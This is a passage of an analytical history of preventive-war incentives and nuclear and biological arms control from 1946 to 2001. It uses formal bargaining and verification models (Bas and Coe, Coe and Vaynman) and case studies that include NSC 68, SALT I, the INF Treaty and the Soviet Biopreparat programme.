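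Some Americans considered stopping the Soviet programme by force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it succeeded. In June, Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of bombs and dropping "one on Stalin" (quoted in Bas and Coe 2012, *Arms Diffusion and War*). The note shows his mood rather than his policy, since he never ordered such an attack.

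American intelligence overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. According to Bas and Coe, the consensus in the late 1940s was that the Soviets would most likely test one by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952. Some influential analysts expected the first test much later. They had little information about the Soviet project and did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some also believed that the United States had cornered the market in uranium.

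The Soviet test made the debate more urgent. In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy. NSC 68 estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. In the title of an article on these years, the historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American lead a "wasting asset". The lead lost value each year, which gave the United States a reason to use it soon.

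Several officials publicly supported preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

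Nitze's group had already considered and rejected a preventive attack. They judged that the available bombs would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that even a victory would make a stable peace harder to build. However, they wanted the United States to be able to pre-empt a Soviet attack that was on its way. Their main recommendation was a rapid military build-up.

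Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, but the idea outlasted his presidency. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the burden of an endless arms contest. He feared it would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. This resembles Powell's point that a state may prefer fighting to the expense of deterring a rival forever.

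### A model of war over a spreading weapon

Fearon and Powell assume in their models that both sides can foresee a power shift. Bas and Coe instead assume that nobody knows exactly when a rival will get a new weapon. The leader already has the weapon, and in each period the laggard gets it with probability λ. The leader would win a war with probability p10 while it alone has the weapon and p11 once both have it. As before, war is final, and it costs the two sides cA and cB per period. The discount factor is δ.

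Because of the commitment problem, the most the laggard can offer is the whole prize until it gets the weapon. The leader attacks if this is not enough, which happens when

p10 − cA + [δ / (1 − δ)] × λ × (p10 − p11 − cA − cB) > 1.

In one of Bas and Coe's examples, p10 is 0.9, p11 is 0.5, both costs are 0.1, δ is 0.9 and λ is 0.2. With these values, immediate war is worth 8 to the leader. Only λ varies in the table.

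| Laggard's chance of getting the weapon each period (λ) | Average wait, in periods | Leader's payoff from war now | Most that peace can pay the leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 8 | 8.76 | A deal exists |
| about 11% | 9 | 8 | 8 | Threshold |
| 20% | 5 | 8 | 7.43 | The leader attacks |
| 100% | 1 | 8 | 6.40 | The leader attacks |

The coming shift is the same size in every row, so only its expected timing determines whether there is war. However, if war reduced the two sides' payoffs by more than 0.4 in total per period, the leader would not attack even when the laggard was certain to get the weapon in the next period.

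A weapons project usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances, which gives the leader a reason to delay war and its losses. If the laggard has a 5% chance of acquiring the weapon this period, the leader can expect about 8.11 from taking the whole prize for one more period and planning to attack in the next, slightly more than from attacking now. But over ten such periods, the laggard has a 40% chance of getting the weapon before the leader acts.

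The laggard has reason to hide its progress, since a leader that saw the laggard nearing success could attack first. Telling the leader that the project is going slowly will not convince it, because a laggard close to success would say the same. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), the leader sees the laggard's progress imperfectly, so it may also attack by mistake.

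War can start before either side has the weapon if one is much more likely to get it first. In one of the 2012 examples, each state has a 10% chance of getting the weapon in each period, and whichever got it first would attack the other. Neither attacks beforehand, because the expected gains and losses cancel out. In another example, one state has a 25% chance and its rival only 1%. The rival attacks at once because its chance of winning a war would fall by an average of about 12 percentage points in the next period alone.

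Bas and Coe see this second pattern in the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel was much closer to a bomb than Egypt. In their account, Israel struck partly because it feared an Egyptian attack on its nuclear programme, though historians dispute this. As an example of war by a state that already has the weapon, they cite the Musket Wars in nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Maori tribes that had bought guns from Europeans attacked tribes that had not yet bought any. Those attacks could have been preventive, but the armed tribes may also have fought simply because victory had become easier.

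### Why the United States did not attack

Bas and Coe suggest that American leaders may have been putting off a war until a Soviet bomb seemed close. The bomb then came sooner than they expected, so they missed their chance to prevent it.

The more common explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its monopoly is that the likely losses looked too high. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. These were too few to cover the long list of Soviet targets, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender. Other scholars, including George Quester and Scott Silverstone, emphasize moral objections to an unprovoked attack that would probably have killed millions of civilians.

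Bas and Coe reply that American weakness was partly a choice. The United States greatly strengthened its forces within two years of starting to rearm in 1950, and it could have done the same in 1946–1948. Perhaps it did not hurry because it thought it had time, but Wu's account of demobilization offers the simpler reason that voters and soldiers wanted the troops home. Bas and Coe's main evidence is that the government's actions matched the intelligence estimates, and they accept that their model cannot show whether high costs alone would have prevented a war.

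They also note that the Soviet Union was careful not to provoke the United States too far before its test and took more risks afterwards, as when it approved North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950. The Berlin blockade fits this pattern poorly because it began in 1948, when the United States still had its monopoly.

The timing explanation is weakest for the years after 1949. In the model, the danger of war ends once both sides have the weapon, but a few Soviet bombs did not end the American advantage, which Nitze's group expected to shrink much further by 1954. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and much stronger conventional forces. It also had clear warning and officials who favoured an attack, so surprise cannot explain why it did not attack.

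The danger of war better explains American restraint in this period, since a war would have exposed western Europe to invasion and, increasingly, American cities to atomic attack. Moral objections probably mattered as well. Truman had political reasons to condemn preventive war in public, so his broadcast is weak evidence of what restrained him. NSC 68 is stronger evidence because it was secret and still raised the moral objection alongside the military ones.

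## Nuclear agreements between near-equals, 1963–1991

By the early 1960s the Soviet Union probably had a second-strike capability against the United States, meaning that it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) reports that by August 1963, when the two countries signed their first major nuclear treaty, President John F. Kennedy had realized that striking first could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation.

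Their arsenals were still far from equal. The warhead totals below are rounded from later estimates and include short-range weapons.

| Treaty | American warheads | Soviet warheads | What it limited | How the parties checked | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own detectors | Underground tests and all weapons |
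| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 30,000 | 9,000 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspectors in states without the bomb | The arsenals of the five nuclear powers |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 27,000 | 14,000 | Launchers for long-range missiles, and missile defences | Satellites and other national means | Bombers, warheads per missile, new designs |
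| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 24,000 | 40,000 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors in both countries, and satellites | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and all longer-range ones |

The two countries' totals were far apart at all four signings. The Soviet Union matched the United States in launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles around 1970, but it could threaten unacceptable retaliation well before that.

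Powell's model implies that mutual vulnerability should ease the commitment problem. When a war would ruin both countries, a few hundred extra missiles hardly change what either can demand, so each can accept a limit without fearing that the other's next programme will be decisive.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s. They signed one ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to war. The crisis convinced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he had nothing more to gain from confrontation.

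Germany also mattered a great deal. Khrushchev had twice demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. Cameron, following Trachtenberg, attributes these demands to the Soviet fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and try to change the postwar borders. A ban on testing in the atmosphere would make it much harder for a country without nuclear weapons to develop them. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

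The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not require the United States to give up its nuclear lead. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that it might even increase that lead, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed. Parity in weapons therefore cannot explain the treaty. Fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis better explains its timing, although the crisis was so frightening partly because each side could already do the other great harm.

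The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union, which had earlier described compulsory inspection as a form of espionage, agreed in principle but wanted fewer visits than the Americans did. The negotiators settled for banning the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

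### How much inspection is too much?

Coe and Vaynman have built a formal theory around this difficulty. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another tries to watch it. The watching state can respond to arming with war, sanctions or an arms race. Both would be better off with a deal in which the first state refrains from arming and the second rewards it with better terms in their disputes. The first state will keep such a deal if

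δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(Wn − Vp).

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Trying to arm costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state can secure Wn instead of Vp, its payoff if the deal collapses. The left side is the expected penalty. S is the total value that the deal saves. A state that cheats loses its share of S if it succeeds in arming, which everyone then sees, or if the other side catches it trying, which happens with probability τ. As before, δ is the discount factor.

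Coe and Vaynman call a deal closed if the watching state relies only on its own spies, intercepted messages and photographs. If these don't make τ high enough, the first state can raise it by admitting inspectors, which makes the deal open. But because of the transparency-security trade-off, inspectors may also raise Wo, the watching state's payoff from an attack or an arms race. The watching state must still prefer the deal to exploiting what it has learned, and the inspected state must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Both can do so only if

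1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ),

where Vc is the inspected state's payoff with no deal and no inspectors.

Suppose again that the whole stream of benefits is worth 10 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. An arms race is worth 5.4 to the watching state and 4 to the other, so a deal would avoid a loss of 0.6. Trying to arm lowers a state's payoff by 0.15 and has a 10% chance of success in each period. A state that succeeds could then secure 9. Any increase that inspectors bring to the watching state's payoff from a conflict reduces the other state's payoff by the same amount.

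| Method of checking | Chance of catching an attempt to arm in one period | Watching state's payoff from conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies only | 30% | 5.4 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| Good satellites | 70% | 5.4 | A closed deal exists |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 5.6 | An open deal exists |
| Inspections anywhere | 95% | 6.0 | No deal, because the inspections reveal too much |

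In this example, a closed deal needs a detection rate of about 51%, and no deal can hold if inspections raise the watching state's payoff above about 5.67. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see any cheating at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

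The severity of the trade-off depends on what the treaty limits and what other secrets are nearby. Checking a ban on turning bomb material into weapons would expose much more than checking a ban on producing the material, because production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while a state can quickly make the material into a weapon at any of many military bases. Inspections are also riskier for a secretive state, because its rivals have more to learn from them. Higher limits can be easier to check, since a state with a hundred warheads gains less from hiding a few extra than a state with none would.

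Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. Between the world wars, the naval treaties were closed deals. There was no open deal on armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared exposing its low stocks. France thought such a deal needed inspections, and the inspection of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had shown that they could work. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

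After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors checking that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had to search his palaces and question the office that hid the weapons programmes. The same office ran his personal security, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections at such sites even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996, and many American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war in 2003. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because an American government that wanted Saddam gone might have attacked anyway.

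The third rivalry Coe and Vaynman examine is the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would reduce Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". A Soviet proposal at the United Nations described the same problem in 1959. Not every proposal on record was sincere, however. According to Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

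### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and superpower collusion

The superpowers had themselves helped spread nuclear technology. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), both abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and shared the technology with allies such as France and China. They then worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

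France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. China's test alarmed American officials, who reasoned that if a country the CIA considered barely able to feed itself could build a bomb, many others could too. McNamara's list of possible new nuclear powers included India, Japan, Sweden and Israel.

The 1968 treaty recognized the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Every other party promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In exchange, as *The Nuclear Club* explains, these states received a recognized right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. Cameron points out that the promise was weak, since it obliged the parties only to pursue talks. The treaty also left the parties free to cooperate on civilian nuclear projects with states that refused to sign.

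Scholars disagree about why so many states accepted the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some see it as a grand bargain from which everyone gained, others as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two explanations. In its model, most states would give up the bomb to avoid living among nuclear-armed neighbours, but a few want it whatever others do. The superpowers have to coerce those few, which is feasible only because most states comply willingly. They also have to act together, because otherwise one could protect or help a state that the other was trying to stop.

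Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden. Each superpower had once hoped that arming selected allies would strengthen its own side. France and China then became far less obedient, and both superpowers concluded that allies with bombs no longer needed their protection. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* similarly models the superpowers as using both threats and bribes.

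The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees about the motive. In a review in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that growing Soviet strength and mutual vulnerability forced the superpowers to stabilize Europe, and that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was partly a by-product. The Soviet Union cared most about West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension but that a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. The superpowers colluded most reliably to stop the spread of nuclear weapons when doing so did not conflict with their other interests. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's 1974 nuclear test, and the United States tolerated some programmes, including Pakistan's after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

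By the end of 1970, 57 states had joined the treaty, and Knox and Squassoni (2021) put the later total at 191. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. The treaty helped the superpowers keep all other states far behind them. Equality between the two made this aim more urgent, since neither could still outbuild the other at will.

### Satellites, SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

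In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections too, because visits to missile factories might reveal how American warheads were designed to get past Soviet defences.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a similar agreement, SALT I, in May 1972. By then the United States was confident it could count Soviet missile silos and submarines by satellite, without inspectors on Soviet soil. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellite monitoring made an agreement without on-site inspections possible.

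Satellites also affected what the two sides chose to limit. Photographs could show silos but not how many missiles were in storage or how many warheads each one carried, so the talks turned from missiles to launchers. For five years, the resulting agreement limited the United States to 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618. For missiles on submarines, the limits were 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, or 710 and 950 if each side dismantled older launchers.

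The companion Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for defending against long-range missiles. Leaving cities undefended on purpose may seem perverse, but a defence becomes much more useful to a state that strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. A defence that could stop 100 would be of little use against a full attack, but it could stop everything the victim had left. A rival that saw such a defence going up would have reason to build more missiles or to fire early. By limiting defences, each country protected the other's second-strike capability, and with it the other's reason to stay calm in a crisis. (The treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002.)

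Comparing the failed freeze with SALT I does not isolate the effect of satellites. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, although the coverage and the government's confidence in it improved later. The missile balance also changed between the two negotiations. A freeze in 1964 would have fixed the Soviet missile force well below the American one, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix that the Soviet Union objected partly for this reason. By 1972 the Soviet Union could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. Satellites explain why the agreement limited launchers, but parity probably did at least as much to bring the Soviet Union to an agreement.

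American politics also mattered. The Vietnam War had turned much of Congress against new weapons, and in August 1969 the Senate approved funds for President Richard Nixon's missile defence by a single vote. Cameron argues that Nixon accepted the Soviet lead in launchers because he doubted that Congress would pay to match it. Nixon also badly needed a diplomatic success by late 1970.

### More weapons under parity

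SALT I did not stop the arms race. Both countries could still deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 MIRVs when the agreement expired in 1977. It also continued work on a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a new bomber, partly to win over the Defense Department and conservatives in Congress.

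MIRVs weakened the stability that the ABM Treaty was meant to protect. If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use at least one missile for each one it destroys. If each missile carries ten accurate warheads, one missile might destroy several in their silos. The economist and leading arms control theorist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons while ignoring such changes in technology.

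Parity gave the United States a reason to keep building nuclear weapons. Its promise to defend its European allies with nuclear weapons if necessary became less believable once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in response. Nixon privately called the policy "baloney". Better weapons were supposed to reassure the allies, who might otherwise have reached their own accommodation with the Soviet Union or built their own bombs. Cameron therefore sees the new weapons as one of the political concessions that the treaties required. The weapons' military value was doubtful. The Soviet Union also kept arming, and by 1987 it had almost three times as many warheads as in 1972.

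### Inspectors and the INF Treaty

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets across Europe. In 1979 the United States and its allies responded with a plan to station new American missiles in Europe and offered talks. Some of these American missiles could reach the Soviet Union within minutes, which gave both sides a stronger incentive to fire first in a crisis.

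Satellites were much less useful for verification here than for SALT I, since a mobile launcher could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials began to realize that under such a rule Soviet inspectors could demand access to American sites that had nothing to do with missiles, and might learn about stealth aircraft and advanced radar.

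One Soviet factory produced the SS-25, which the treaty would allow, but the missile's first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. Opening every missile to tell them apart would have shown the Americans far more than they needed to know. American engineers instead developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could distinguish the two types by measuring a missile's second stage through its canister. After the treaty took effect, the Soviet side complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules permitted.

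Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and it lasted until 2019. It required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles in the agreed range, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited declared bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country.

Coe and Vaynman take the treaty as proof that states can reach a deal once the trade-off becomes mild. The sensor supports this view, but much of what changed was Soviet opinion. In 1986 the head of the Soviet general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. Gorbachev's civilian colleagues overruled him because they thought inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. It is therefore hard to separate the trade-off from the change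 of leadership that led Moscow to reassess it.

### Parity against other explanations

The INF talks failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987, although both countries had secure second-strike forces throughout, so parity does not explain the change. Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval can create an opening for agreement by making a rival harder to predict. If a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, it will not negotiate. If political change brings that figure closer to 50%, a treaty with intrusive inspections may become worth the risk. When upheaval affects states that already trust each other, they instead hedge by putting their informal arrangements in writing, with little more than an exchange of reports to check compliance.

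In Vaynman's account, the INF Treaty came about by the riskier path. Reagan's advisers met in his Miami hotel in September 1987 and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including his party's losses in the 1986 elections and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

The theory fits this treaty well, but upheaval alone was not enough, because the talks collapsed during the period between November 1982 and March 1985 when three Soviet leaders died. SALT I is also hard for the theory to explain, because two distrustful rivals signed it without any inspections during great turmoil in American politics. Satellites may have served as a substitute for inspections.

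In earlier work, Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the other side was to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections had carried no military risk, governments could have satisfied the hawks by accepting as many as the hawks wanted. This argument probably understates other domestic motives, such as Nixon's need for a success before an election.

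The expense of the arms race gave both governments a motive to reach agreements throughout the period. By one estimate, the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The CIA estimated in 1978 that the Soviet military as a whole took 11–13% of national output, and independent scholars later estimated 15–17% for the late 1980s. But the burden was also heavy in years without agreements, and after 1972 both sides kept spending on weapons that SALT I did not cover. Expense mattered most when a government could no longer pass it on to its public, as when Nixon met resistance in Congress and Gorbachev faced a stagnating economy.

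SALT I is the strongest evidence that parity aided cooperation, because the Soviet Union would hardly have agreed to freeze its missile force while it was far behind. However, cooperation continued as Soviet power later declined. In July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, it and the United States signed the START treaty, which limited each country to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers under agreed counting rules. The treaty allowed far more inspections than either government would have accepted in 1964.

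## The ban on biological weapons and its violation, 1969–2001

In April 1972, about six weeks before SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. On paper it went much further than SALT I, because it outlawed a whole class of weapons instead of limiting their numbers. But it gave the parties no way to check on one another, and the Soviet government had already approved a large secret programme that would violate it.

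### The American renunciation

The United States had run a germ weapons programme since 1943. According to the National Security Archive, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended a review in April 1969, partly because he expected public criticism. That November President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), officials also had to stop using the combined term "chemical and biological warfare". Separating the two mattered because Nixon was keeping chemical weapons for retaliation, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

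The strategic case for the decision rested on the American nuclear arsenal. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. They add little to the power of a state that can already destroy any enemy's cities, but they might give a weak state a cheap way to threaten millions of people. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who urged the White House to end the programme, argued that the United States had more to lose than to gain if such weapons spread. On this reasoning, the United States gave up a weapon to slow the spread of a technology that would have narrowed its lead over other states.

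*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this motive as plausible but notes that secret American field trials had already shown how many people germ weapons could kill. Nixon's message that the weapons had little military use was therefore misleading. The review adds that Nixon was under heavy criticism at the time for the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

The renunciation even helped spread some of the technology. The United States declassified many documents from its old programme in the 1970s, and a Soviet germ bomblet closely resembled an American design, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

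The United States gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return, which optimists about parity would not expect a leading country to do. But it did not depend on these weapons, so the case is weak evidence about whether a leading country would give up a technology central to its power.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bars its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them and bars parties from helping anyone else obtain them. The parties had nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

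Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends largely on what its government intends to do with the germs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had tried to spare nuclear inspectors from judging such intentions.

Inspection would have been difficult under any rules. A vaccine plant can also grow germs for weapons, and a state that destroyed its stock could regrow it from a small sample. The Soviet Union still objected to inspectors on its soil. American officials accepted a treaty without inspections largely because they thought germ weapons had so little value to a nuclear power that cheating would hardly matter.

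Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable deal shows when this reasoning is sound. In the earlier numerical example, successful cheating was worth 9 and a deal needed a 51% chance of detection. If successful cheating were worth only 6.2, the deal would hold even with no chance of detection. The American reasoning depended on cheating being worth about that little, but the Soviet officials who decided the matter evidently thought it was worth more.

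### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the results were so poor that its military leaders considered ending the programme. Instead, the Soviet Union decided to expand it, some time between 1969 and 1971 according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but reported to the defence ministry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* dates Biopreparat's founding to 1973, but the order that formally created it dates from April 1974.

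Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme, alongside facilities in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, as well as a large open-air testing ground. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak.

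These scientists worked on human diseases, including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and on diseases that kill livestock and crops. The programme used genetic engineering to look for strains that were harder to treat or identify, whereas older programmes had mostly relied on germs found in nature. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested its best-known germ warhead for a long-range missile, the SS-18, although some accounts say it had such weapons.

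*Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as meagre and often dubious. It reports that Western governments learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

An anthrax outbreak nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979. It occurred in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

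After meeting with Soviet physicians in 1988, Meselson thought the meat explanation was plausible but needed more evidence. His team could not visit the city until 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 patients probably were in the daytime during the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19, and three more lived in it. Several patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training at a neighbouring army base, starting on 2 April. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. Between the start of the training and the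 first recorded human illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April. This pattern is very hard to explain by bad meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the leak to workers who removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it.

At least 66 people died. Meselson and colleagues documented those deaths and 11 survivors, while the Soviet physicians had reported 64 deaths. Witnesses have put the toll at about 105 and one article at as many as a thousand, but the true figure is uncertain because of the missing records.

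Even proof of a leak would not have shown that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, which allows vaccine development. Officials at Compound 19 later said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980 but never took a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention. That May Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak, said the KGB had acknowledged that "our military developments were the cause" of it. In September Russia promised to open its sites to American and British visitors, but it never let them into the military institutes. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet work was purely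 defensive.

### Why the Soviet Union broke the ban

Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine why the Soviet government wanted biological weapons or whom it planned to use them against. The government's papers on these decisions remain secret, and the two relied heavily on interviews with about a dozen former weapons scientists, who were not cleared to know what the top leaders had discussed.

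One likely motive was fear of falling behind in biotechnology. Until 1964 Soviet leaders had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and had banned biologists from teaching it. When Western scientists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, few Soviet microbiologists understood the work. The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, reportedly wrote to the party leadership in 1970 or early 1971 that the country needed the new techniques for weapons. Zilinskas thinks he also warned that the American military would probably use them. (The account of the letter comes from a defector who had heard about it from friends.)

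If the Soviet Union's main motive was fear of falling behind in biotechnology, the convention did little to ease it. American universities and companies were still free to extend their lead, and the United States could later have turned their discoveries into weapons faster than the Soviet Union could. The ban also made cheating more attractive, since a rival that has given up a weapon is less likely to prepare defences against it. A secret weapon could not deter an attack or win concessions, but Soviet planners may have wanted germs to use against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China, whose troops had clashed with theirs on the border in 1969. Fear of falling behind explains investment in biotechnology better than it explains a weapons programme, because the convention allowed civilian and defensive research.

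Soviet officials may also have believed that the United States was cheating. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American germ weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret. The United States had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a covert disinformation campaign implying that it had a hidden programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and accept that it may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. But Leitenberg told Congress that his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists had convinced him that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

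A laggard that expects the leader to cheat will see an unverified ban as a trap, as in Jervis's stag hunt, and inspections might reassure it. But the Soviet Union had resisted inspections for years. That is odd for a government worried mainly about American cheating, although it also had military secrets to protect. Zilinskas adds that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme had ended, even if they did not tell everyone else.

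A third explanation is that the programme served the interests of scientists and officers. Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology, and colleagues said he had little personal interest in weapons. He supposedly remarked that the party leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His main military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, had run the old programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. The Politburo usually left such choices to the military, whose intelligence service often exaggerated American capabilities. A new weapons programme may also have helped the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, answer critics of his closer relations with the United States, much as Nixon's new missiles helped win over American conservatives.

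If so, the government may never have weighed the treaty's benefits against those of cheating. A ban without inspectors gives sceptical officials no independent evidence to challenge those who want the weapon. This ban also strengthened the programme's advocates by increasing secrecy. Because the work was about to become illegal, the government classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons, so very few insiders knew enough to object.

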